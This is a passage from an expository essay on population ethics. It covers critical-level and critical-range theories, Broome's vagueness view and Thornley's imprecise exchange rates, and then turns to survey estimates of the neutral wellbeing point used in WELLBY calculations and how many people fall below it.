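Rabinowicz accepts that the range is greedy and denies that this is a fault. A neutral change might leave the value of the world exactly as it was, or it might only make the world neither better nor worse. A change of the first kind could not cancel Eve's loss, but adding Cain is a change of the second kind, because it produces a world that is incommensurate with the old one. Broome's first statement of the intuition is only that the addition makes the world neither better nor worse.

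This reply removes the appearance of incoherence. But the intuition was useful because it let us ignore population when judging a policy, and the reply doesn't restore that. Someone who accepts a greedy range still has to estimate how many people a climate policy will add, and given that estimate, they will often be unable to reach any verdict.

Broome also complains that nothing explains why the worlds would be incommensurate. Sartre's student faces a clash between patriotism and love, whereas the worlds with and without Cain differ only in the amount of a single value. Rabinowicz replies with a theory of value on which one world is better than another if we are required to prefer it. If we are permitted to prefer either, the two are *on a par*, which is one way of being incommensurate. Someone who sets the threshold for adding people below 2 will prefer C to A, and someone who sets it above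 2 will prefer A. Rabinowicz thinks it would be dogmatic to insist that only one threshold is permissible.

Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, replies that this doesn't explain why both preferences are permissible. We may usually prefer either of two things when there are reasons for each, but it is hard to see what reason there could be against adding a good life that affects nobody else. A defender might say that the addition makes the world worse according to the higher thresholds. Nebel answers that a low ranking by some threshold is no more a real flaw in a world than a pundit's low opinion is in a president. His objection is strong when the added life is simply good, but weaker when the life contains a lot of good and a lot of bad, because then there are reasons both for and against adding it.

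### One level, but a vague one

In *Weighing Lives*, Broome concludes that there is exactly one critical level but that its location is indeterminate. He relies on a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism. On this theory, a vague word such as "better" can be made precise in several admissible ways, which he calls its *sharpenings*. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if false on every one, and indeterminate if true on some and false on others.

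Each sharpening sets the critical level at a single number, and with that number the critical-level formula ranks every population. At level 1, world A has a value of 2 + 3 = 5 and world C has a value of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so C is better. At level 3, A has a value of 1 and C has a value of 0, so A is better. If both levels are admissible, it is indeterminate which world is better.

Vagueness is therefore as greedy as incommensurateness, and Broome admits this. In a large-scale case from Rabinowicz, Adam and Eve fall from 30 and 40 to 3 each, while 100 new people are added at 3. If the neutral level is 1, total wellbeing above that level rises from 68 to 204, so the change is an improvement. If the neutral level is 3, the total falls from 64 to 0, so the change is for the worse. Broome can say that he never offered vagueness as an account of neutrality, so he can't be faulted for making neutral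 things greedy. But if the vague zone were wide, we would also be unable to say that global warming is bad. Broome accepts something close to this, saying we have no right to assume warming will be bad just because it will kill millions.

Broome prefers a vague level to a range because he thinks a range would have vague borders, and that vague borders leave no room for a definite range. Near the top of the supposed range, there would be a level at which it is indeterminate whether adding a person makes the world better. Adding someone at this level definitely wouldn't make the world worse, because adding someone at a lower level, well inside the range, wouldn't either. Broome thinks the *collapsing principle* rules out this combination: if y is definitely not better than x, and we cannot deny that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The principle implies that adding the person makes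 the world better, which contradicts the assumption that this is indeterminate.

The principle is attractive because x seems to be ahead of y if x might count as better and y can't. But Rabinowicz reports a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one has better rhetorical skills, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. The less eloquent one is definitely not better, but it doesn't follow that the more eloquent one is. Similarly, adding Cain near the top of the range makes one difference to the world, which is definitely not for the worse, but it is indeterminate whether it is for the better.

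In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome now accepts that the collapsing principle has exceptions, having been persuaded by an example from Luke Elson. Elson prefers to holiday in a large country but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

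Broome considers Elson's example contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in common cases. He has another argument against a definite range. If we gradually improve one of two incommensurate options, it seems to come steadily closer to being better than the other. Vagueness explains this, because the option becomes better on more and more sharpenings. But in a definite range every level has the same status, because adding a person at any of them is definitely neither better nor worse. Broome describes this evidence as inconclusive too, so a range with vague edges remains possible.

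Broome's own view also has a problem, which depends on the width of the vague zone. If the zone is narrow, a vast number of people just above it outrank any population of excellent lives, and a vast number just below it rank beneath any number of people in agony. If the zone is wide, the view leaves easy comparisons undecided. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example with a zone from 0 to 10, in which four people are at 10, 10, 5 and 5 in one world and three people are at 10, 10 and 1 in another. The world with four people has a higher total and a higher average, and its worst-off people are better off. It scores 30 against 21 if the critical level is 0, but −10 against −9 if the level is 10, so it isn't definitely better. Broome settles for whatever width gives the least implausible compromise.

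### The economists' critical band

Economists had already replaced the single level with an interval. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) trace the idea to Blackorby and Donaldson's 1992 reply to Broome, who had argued that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. The resulting theory, *critical-band utilitarianism*, compares populations of the same size by their total wellbeing. When the sizes differ, one population is at least as good as another only if the critical-level formula gives it at least as high a value for every level in the band. If its value is higher at some levels and lower at others, the two populations are incommensurate.

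The table applies a band from 0 to 5 to three populations and compares the results with those of Broome's theory, on the assumption that every level in the band is an admissible sharpening.

| Comparison | Values at level 0 | Values at level 5 | Critical band | Broome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 50 and ten at −20 | 500 and −200 | 450 and −250 | Ten at 50 are better | Ten at 50 are definitely better |
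| Ten at 50 and 1,000 at 1 | 500 and 1,000 | 450 and −4,000 | Incommensurate | Indeterminate which is better |
| Ten at −20 and 1,000 at 1 | −200 and 1,000 | −250 and −4,000 | Incommensurate | Indeterminate which is better |

The band avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because the 1,000 barely good lives at 1 are not better than the ten excellent lives at 50. It also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because the ten miserable lives at −20 are not better than the 1,000. But Nebel points out that weaker versions of both remain, because the ten at 50 are not better than the 1,000 and the ten at −20 are not worse. Raising the bottom of the band to 3 would make the ten at 50 clearly better than the 1,000. It would also bring back the full Sadistic Conclusion by making the ten at −20 better than the 1,000, since at level 3 the ten total −230 and the 1,000 total −2,000.

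Broome's theory has the same formal structure as the band but a different interpretation. On his theory, it is true that either one of the populations is better or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. On the band, neither population is better and they are not equally good. As Broome himself says, the difference has little practical importance, because it is just as hard to know what to choose either way.

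Bossert and colleagues also point out that many writers had wrongly treated the critical band as identical to *critical-range utilitarianism*, which counts a population as better than one of a different size only if it is strictly better at every critical level in the interval. The two theories can disagree at the endpoints. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 5, including both endpoints. Adding a person at exactly 5 leaves a population's value unchanged if the critical level is 5 and raises it at every lower level. The critical band counts this addition as an improvement, whereas the critical range makes the two populations incommensurate. Adding a person at exactly 0 makes the world worse according to the band, but not according to the range.

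The theories coincide if the interval excludes both endpoints. Bossert and colleagues favour excluding them, because if adding a person at some level is neither good nor bad, a tiny change in the level should not alter this. They also prove, under weak assumptions, that the set of levels at which additions are incommensurate has no gaps. If levels 1 and 3 are in the set, level 2 must be too. If adding someone at 2 made the world better, adding someone at 3 would too, and if adding someone at 2 made it worse, so would adding someone at 1.

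### Undistinguished lives

The range fails to rank miserable lives below good ones because it includes levels at which a life is good for the person who lives it. Rabinowicz suggests that the range might instead consist of lives that are neither better nor worse for the person than non-existence. Johan Gustafsson defends a view of this kind, which Thornley discusses in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. Gustafsson adds *undistinguished* lives as a fourth category alongside good, bad and neutral ones. A neutral life is exactly as good as the standard for neutrality, while an undistinguished life is incommensurate with that standard.

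Suppose all lives from 0 to 5 are undistinguished, so that lives above 5 are good and lives below 0 are bad. The 1,000 people at 1 no longer have good lives, so the theory doesn't imply that miserable lives are no worse than good ones. If the 1,000 people were at 6, their lives would be good, and they would rank above the ten at −20 at every level in the range. A huge number of people just above 5 would still outrank the ten at 50, but this is less troubling because lives above 5 are much better than any bad life.

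Nebel's objection to Rabinowicz's version also applies here. He imagines a lizard whose whole life is two minutes of mild pleasure. If this life is good, then enough such lizards would be better than any population of excellent human lives. If it is undistinguished, we need some reason to prefer, for the lizard's sake, that it had never existed. The lizard's life may be boring, but Nebel says that non-existence is no more interesting.

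Thornley uses a similar idea to argue against every critical range. In the example, each life in a series contains a minute of dreamless sleep. The first life also contains some happiness, and each later life contains slightly less until one contains only the sleep. The lives after that contain increasing amounts of suffering. A critical range covers more than one level, so if the steps are small enough, the range must include a life with some happiness and no suffering or one with some suffering and no happiness.

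Suppose a life at level 1 contains a little happiness and nothing bad. If we add 176 such lives to the ten people at 50, the population's value at critical level 5 is 450 − 704 = −254, which is below the −250 of the ten people at −20. So the ten excellent lives and 176 mildly pleasant ones are not better than ten miserable lives, even if nobody in the larger population ever suffers, and this is no easier to believe if we call the pleasant lives undistinguished.

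A critical range also can't explain why populations of the same size can be incommensurate, because the critical level cancels out of the comparison. Thornley imagines a drab life of muzak and potatoes and a turbulent life with great highs and lows. Neither seems better, and adding ketchup to the drab life doesn't make it seem better than the turbulent one. Gustafsson allows a range for moments as well as for whole lives, which can make lives of different lengths incommensurate, but this doesn't explain Thornley's example if the two lives are equally long.

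### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley's alternative is to locate the imprecision in how we weigh the good things in a life against the bad. In the simplest version, the value of a life with h units of happiness and s units of suffering is

p × h − (1 − p) × s,

where p can be any number from, say, 0.4 to 0.6. The value of a population is the sum of the values of its lives, and one population is at least as good as another only if this is so for every permitted p.

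An empty life has a value of 0 whatever p is, so adding one leaves the world exactly as good as before and cannot cancel out other gains or losses. A life with some happiness and no suffering is always good. A life with 6 units of suffering is good if it has at least 9 units of happiness, bad if it has 4 or fewer, and neither in between. With 60 units of suffering, the corresponding figures are 90 and 40. The threshold is thus a single point for an empty life and a widening range for lives that contain more. This also gives the explanation Broome and Nebel asked for, because a life falls in the range only when it contains both good and bad. Since adding a life improves the world exactly when the life is good for the person who lives it, the view never ranks bad lives above good ones.

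The view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because it counts a life of dreamless sleep plus the pleasure of eating one gumdrop as good, and enough of these lives are better than any population of excellent ones. Thornley finds this acceptable if we imagine such a life rather than our own lives reduced to muzak and potatoes, which would also contain boredom and longing.

The view also remains greedy about mixed lives. A life with 9 units of happiness and 9 of suffering has a value between −1.8 and 1.8, depending on p, so adding enough of these lives can neutralise any gain or loss to other people. Nearly every human life contains both happiness and suffering. Broome's difficulty with global warming therefore remains if enough of the lives warming adds or prevents fall in the range.

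## Where does the neutral point fall on a survey scale, and how many people are below it?

How troubling the Repugnant Conclusion is depends partly on what a life barely above zero is like. Parfit mentioned two kinds, one with enough ecstasies to make its agonies seem just worth enduring, and one of poor quality throughout. He asked readers to imagine the second, "drabber kind", as Broome quotes him, in which "there is very little happiness". Parfit also pictured excellent lives losing the best things one at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes it, people lose Mozart's music first, then Haydn's, then Venice, until they have only "muzak and potatoes".

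If Parfit is right, a normal life in a rich country is well above zero, and the people in the huge population live much worse than that. J. L. Mackie, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg think instead that a life barely worth living may not differ much from a normal privileged one. The people in the huge population would then live about as well as most readers of philosophy, which makes it easier to accept that a large enough population of this kind could be better than one of ten billion people with far better lives.

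The problem with this reply is that if privileged lives are only just above zero, a great many less fortunate people are probably below it. A total utilitarian would have to say that, apart from their effects on others, the world would have been better without those lives. A positive critical level makes the problem worse, because even privileged lives might fall below it.

Christoph Fehige puts zero higher still. He thinks a frustrated preference makes a life worse but a satisfied one adds nothing, so the best possible life is at zero. The Repugnant Conclusion is then true only trivially, because there are no excellent lives to compare with the drab ones. But few people will believe another implication of Fehige's view, that one year with every preference satisfied is as good as a hundred such years and better than a hundred years with a single preference frustrated.

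Millions of people have rated their lives from 0 to 10 in surveys. These ratings might help settle how far ordinary lives are above the neutral level, but we would need to know which score is neutral.

### What the neutral point does to a calculation

To compare saving lives with improving them, economists and charities need to know the *neutral point*, the score that marks the line between positive and negative wellbeing. Their unit is the *WELLBY*, one point on a 0 to 10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. Raising someone from 6 to 8 for a year produces 2 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point N is, because N drops out of the subtraction: (8 − N) − (6 − N) = 2. But a person has no score for a year she doesn't live, so to value an added year of life, the analyst has to compare her score with N.

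The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much they raise wellbeing, gives this formula for the value of saving a life:

Σ (Wₜ − N) × (1 − δ)ᵗ + G × R

Wₜ is the person's expected score in year t, δ is a discount rate for uncertainty about the future, and the sum covers every year she gains. G is the grief that each of R other people avoids because she survives.

Suppose saving someone's life would give her another 30 years at a life satisfaction of 7. Ignoring grief and discounting, saving her is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5. If the neutral point is 2, saving her is worth (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 WELLBYs, two and a half times as much.

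The choice of neutral point can also change which of two options is better. *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023) compares raising 100 people's wellbeing from 6 to 8 for a year with giving 100 people at 6 an extra year of life. The first is worth 200 WELLBYs. The second is worth 600 if the neutral point is 0, but only 100 if it is 5. The two are equal if the neutral point is 4, and the extra year does harm if it is above 6.

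### Eight estimates

In September 2026, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute collected the existing estimates and found eight, from five groups of researchers. IDinsight, a research organisation, interviewed people in Ghana and Kenya in 2019. Samuelsson and colleagues ran a pilot survey in the UK. Peasgood and colleagues used time trade-offs, a method from health economics in which people choose between a longer life in a worse state and a shorter one in a better state. Moss ran two small surveys for the think tank Rethink Priorities. Jamison and colleagues surveyed 600 people in each of Brazil, China and the UK.

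| Estimate | What respondents had to judge | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | The step of a 0 to 10 ladder at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | IDinsight |
| 1.26 | The life satisfaction at which life stops being worth living | 79, UK | Samuelsson and colleagues |
| 2.00 | Time trade-offs | 75, UK | Peasgood and colleagues (unpublished) |
| 2.39 | Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | Jamison and colleagues (not yet published) |
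| 2.49 | The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | Moss (unpublished) |
| 2.54 | Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | Jamison and colleagues (not yet published) |
| 5.30 | The point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | Samuelsson and colleagues |
| 6.05 | The minimally acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | Moss (unpublished) |

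The mean of the eight estimates is 2.82, but none of them is very close to it. Six lie between 0.56 and 2.54, with a mean of about 1.9, and the other two are above 5. Weighting by sample size gives a mean of 2.58, but this mostly reflects one survey, by Jamison and colleagues, which accounts for 88% of the weight.

Five of the eight estimates are unpublished, and apart from Jamison's survey no sample exceeds 128 people. The UK Treasury's guidance on wellbeing cites Peasgood's figure of 2. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on it, because the paper isn't available anywhere, the sample is small, and time trade-offs may not suit a wellbeing scale. Jamison's survey is much larger but, like Moss's surveys, it used a scale from 0 to 100 that combined several ideas. Moss's scale, for example, ran from the worst pain, suffering and unhappiness to the best pleasure, positive experience and happiness,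 so it is unclear which of these each respondent had in mind.

The wording of the question seems to affect the estimates most. Dupret and Plant observe that people give higher numbers when asked where wellbeing is neutral than when asked about death or whether life is worth living. That fits most of the table but doesn't explain the highest estimate, which came from a question about living an extra year. Perhaps the phrase "minimally acceptable" led people to think of a decent standard of living instead of the point where they would be better off dead.

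### Two questions in one survey

The pilot survey shows the effect of wording most clearly, because the same people answered both questions. Samuelsson and colleagues asked 128 people recruited online where they would put themselves if they were exactly as satisfied as dissatisfied with their lives, and 69.5% answered 5. They asked 79 of the respondents at what level of satisfaction their lives would stop being worth living for them, disregarding any effects on others. Of these 79, 48.1% answered 0 and 21.5% answered 1.

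The average of 1.26 doesn't show that for nearly half of these people, only the lowest score on the scale, if any, marks a life not worth living. Someone who thinks no level of dissatisfaction could make her life not worth living can't choose a lower number. She could answer "other", but the average excludes those answers.

Samuelsson and his co-authors suggest several reasons why the two averages differ. Respondents may not think wellbeing consists of life satisfaction. If they value happiness instead, and expect to be happy even when dissatisfied, they can consistently want to go on living at 2. They may also have ignored the instruction to set aside their families, or imagined being very dissatisfied for a while and then recovering. Or they may have felt it would be wrong to call any life not worth living unless it was truly miserable.

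The researchers could not tell which of these explanations was right, so 1.26 could be a poor estimate of neutral life satisfaction or a good estimate of something else. Participants may also have misunderstood the questions. When the researchers tested a longer version of the survey on 24 people, many gave implausibly high answers to the neutrality questions, so the researchers shortened and simplified it.

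People may also use the scale differently. In the pilot, people placed the balance point an average of 0.19 points higher for each extra point of their own life satisfaction, so someone at 8 would place it about 0.8 points higher than someone at 4. When asked what 0 meant, 47.7% chose the least satisfied that any human could be, and 33.6% chose the least satisfied they personally could become. A score of 2 is probably much worse under the first interpretation than under the second, so a single neutral point for everyone is at best an approximation.

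### Can theory choose the number?

If people can't tell us where the neutral point is, we might try to work it out. The natural candidate is 5, the middle of the scale. Someone at 5 is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, so if wellbeing is life satisfaction, her wellbeing is presumably zero. But many people are below 5, and a neutral point of 5 implies that extending their lives would be bad for them. Dupret and Plant think 5 is arguably too high for this reason.

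This objection assumes that most of those lives are good, which is part of what Parfit and Tännsjö disagree about. Someone who thinks ordinary lives are close to neutral won't be surprised if a large minority are below neutral. The objection is stronger as a point about individuals, since many people who report a 4 want to go on living and don't seem to be making a mistake.

A neutral point of 0 avoids this implication but means that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a score below 0. This is especially hard to accept on the ladder that Gallup uses, where 0 is the worst possible life. Any number between 0 and 5 avoids both extremes, but Dupret and Plant call such a choice ad hoc, since no theory of wellbeing implies 2 or 3 in particular.

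Each measure of wellbeing may have its own neutral point. For a hedonist, a life is neutral when the person is on balance neither happy nor unhappy, which would be 5 on a happiness scale if people use the midpoint to mean that. If wellbeing is life satisfaction, there is more room to let people decide for themselves at what score their lives are worth continuing. A neutral point of 2 for life satisfaction could be consistent with one of 5 for happiness if people who score 2 on the first scale expect to score about 5 on the second.

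That last idea is testable, but none of the eight estimates tests it. The *World Happiness Report 2026* finds that positive emotions are twice as frequent as negative ones, which is some evidence that the average person is above neutral on a hedonist view. But it is weak evidence about people at 2. Frequency also doesn't measure intensity, and an hour of severe pain may outweigh several hours of mild enjoyment.

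### How many people are below it?

Gallup interviews about a thousand adults a year in nearly every country. It asks them to imagine a ladder, with the best possible life for them at step 10 and the worst at step 0, and to say which step they are on now. In *The Inequality of Wellbeing* (2023), Layard and De Neve give the share of the world's adults on each step in 2015–17. They report 3.1% on step 0, 3.1% on step 1, 5.6% on step 2, 9.4% on step 3, 11.3% on step 4 and 25.3% on step 5. The remaining 42% or so were higher.

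| Neutral point | Below it | Exactly at it | Below it if half of those at it are really lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% | about 5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 5.6% | about 9% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 25.3% | about 45% |

The last column allows for rounding. People can only answer in whole numbers, so the true level of those who answer 5 may be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5. Whole-number answers also mean that a small change in the neutral point can greatly change the share of people below it. If the neutral point is 5, about a third of adults answered below it. If it is 5.30, as the pilot survey estimated, everyone who answered 5 is below it too, and the share rises to 57.8%. The six lower estimates from the surveys give shares between 3.1% and 11.8%.

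On most survey estimates, the great majority of adults are above neutral. The average was 5.3, which is 3.3 points above a neutral point of 2. In *The Case for Wellbeing*, Layard and De Neve (2023) put the British average at 7.2, which is 1.9 points above even a neutral point of 5.30. This fits Parfit's picture of privileged lives better than Tännsjö's, though the scale doesn't define how many points above neutral still counts as "barely" above it.

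The data are about a decade old. Happier Lives Institute's *6 lessons about world happiness from the World Happiness Report* puts the population-weighted average for 2024 at 5.3, the same as before, so the older distribution is probably still a reasonable guide. But the share of people at the bottom may have changed even though the average did not.

A more serious assumption is that a neutral point found with one survey question also applies to another. Only IDinsight used a ladder. Layard and De Neve treat ladder scores as life satisfaction scores because the two measures rank countries almost identically in Gallup's data, with a correlation of 0.94. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) gives reasons for doubt. In the Global Flourishing Study, where the same people in 22 countries answered both questions in 2023, Egypt ranked near the top for life satisfaction and near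 the bottom on the ladder.

The same question can also produce different answers in different surveys. African respondents' life satisfaction averaged 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's. A shift of that size would move many people across any of the neutral points in the table. The estimate for a neutral point of 1 is especially unreliable because it counts only people who answered 0. The Happier Lives Institute notes that people in the Middle East and North Africa are unusually likely to choose 0, 5 or 10, so some may use 0 as a round number for a bad life rather than the worst possible one.

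### From a score to a life

Even with a perfect estimate of these shares, we would not know how many people have lives that are bad as a whole, because each answer describes one moment. Suppose the neutral point is 2, and a woman spends 60 years at 7 and then five years at 1. A survey in her last five years would count her as below neutral, but if we add up each year's distance from the neutral point, her lifetime wellbeing is 60 × 5 − 5 × 1 = 295. Someone who reports a 4 today after decades at 0 would count as above neutral, though their lifetime total may be negative. The surveys also leave out children, including those who die before they are old enough to answer.

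Many low scores don't last. Layard and De Neve report a study in which people rated their life satisfaction twice, two weeks apart, and the correlation between the two answers was only 0.55, so some of the people who answered 0 or 1 would have given a higher number two weeks later. Gallup classifies people as "suffering" if they rate both their present life and their expected life in five years at 4 or below. According to The New York Times' *Why more people in the world are feeling hopeful (except Americans)*, 7% of people worldwide were in this group in a survey of 142 countries. The share who rated their present life at 4 or below was 32.5% in 2015–17. The years differ, and Gallup may average across countries differently, but the gap suggests that many people with low scores expect their lives to improve, though they may be too optimistic.

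The surveys also provide little evidence about which lives are worth starting. A question about when death would be better concerns whether a life is worth continuing, and the person answering already has plans and attachments that death would cut short, which nobody has before they exist. Jamison and colleagues came closest to asking about existence itself, and their estimates for dying and non-existence differ by only 0.15. Respondents may put the two thresholds in nearly the same place, or they may have read "non-existence" to mean death.

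Suppose everyone agreed that the neutral point is 2. A life of 70 years at 3 would then have a lifetime wellbeing of 70. Adding that life would improve the world if the critical level is zero, but worsen it if the critical level is 100.
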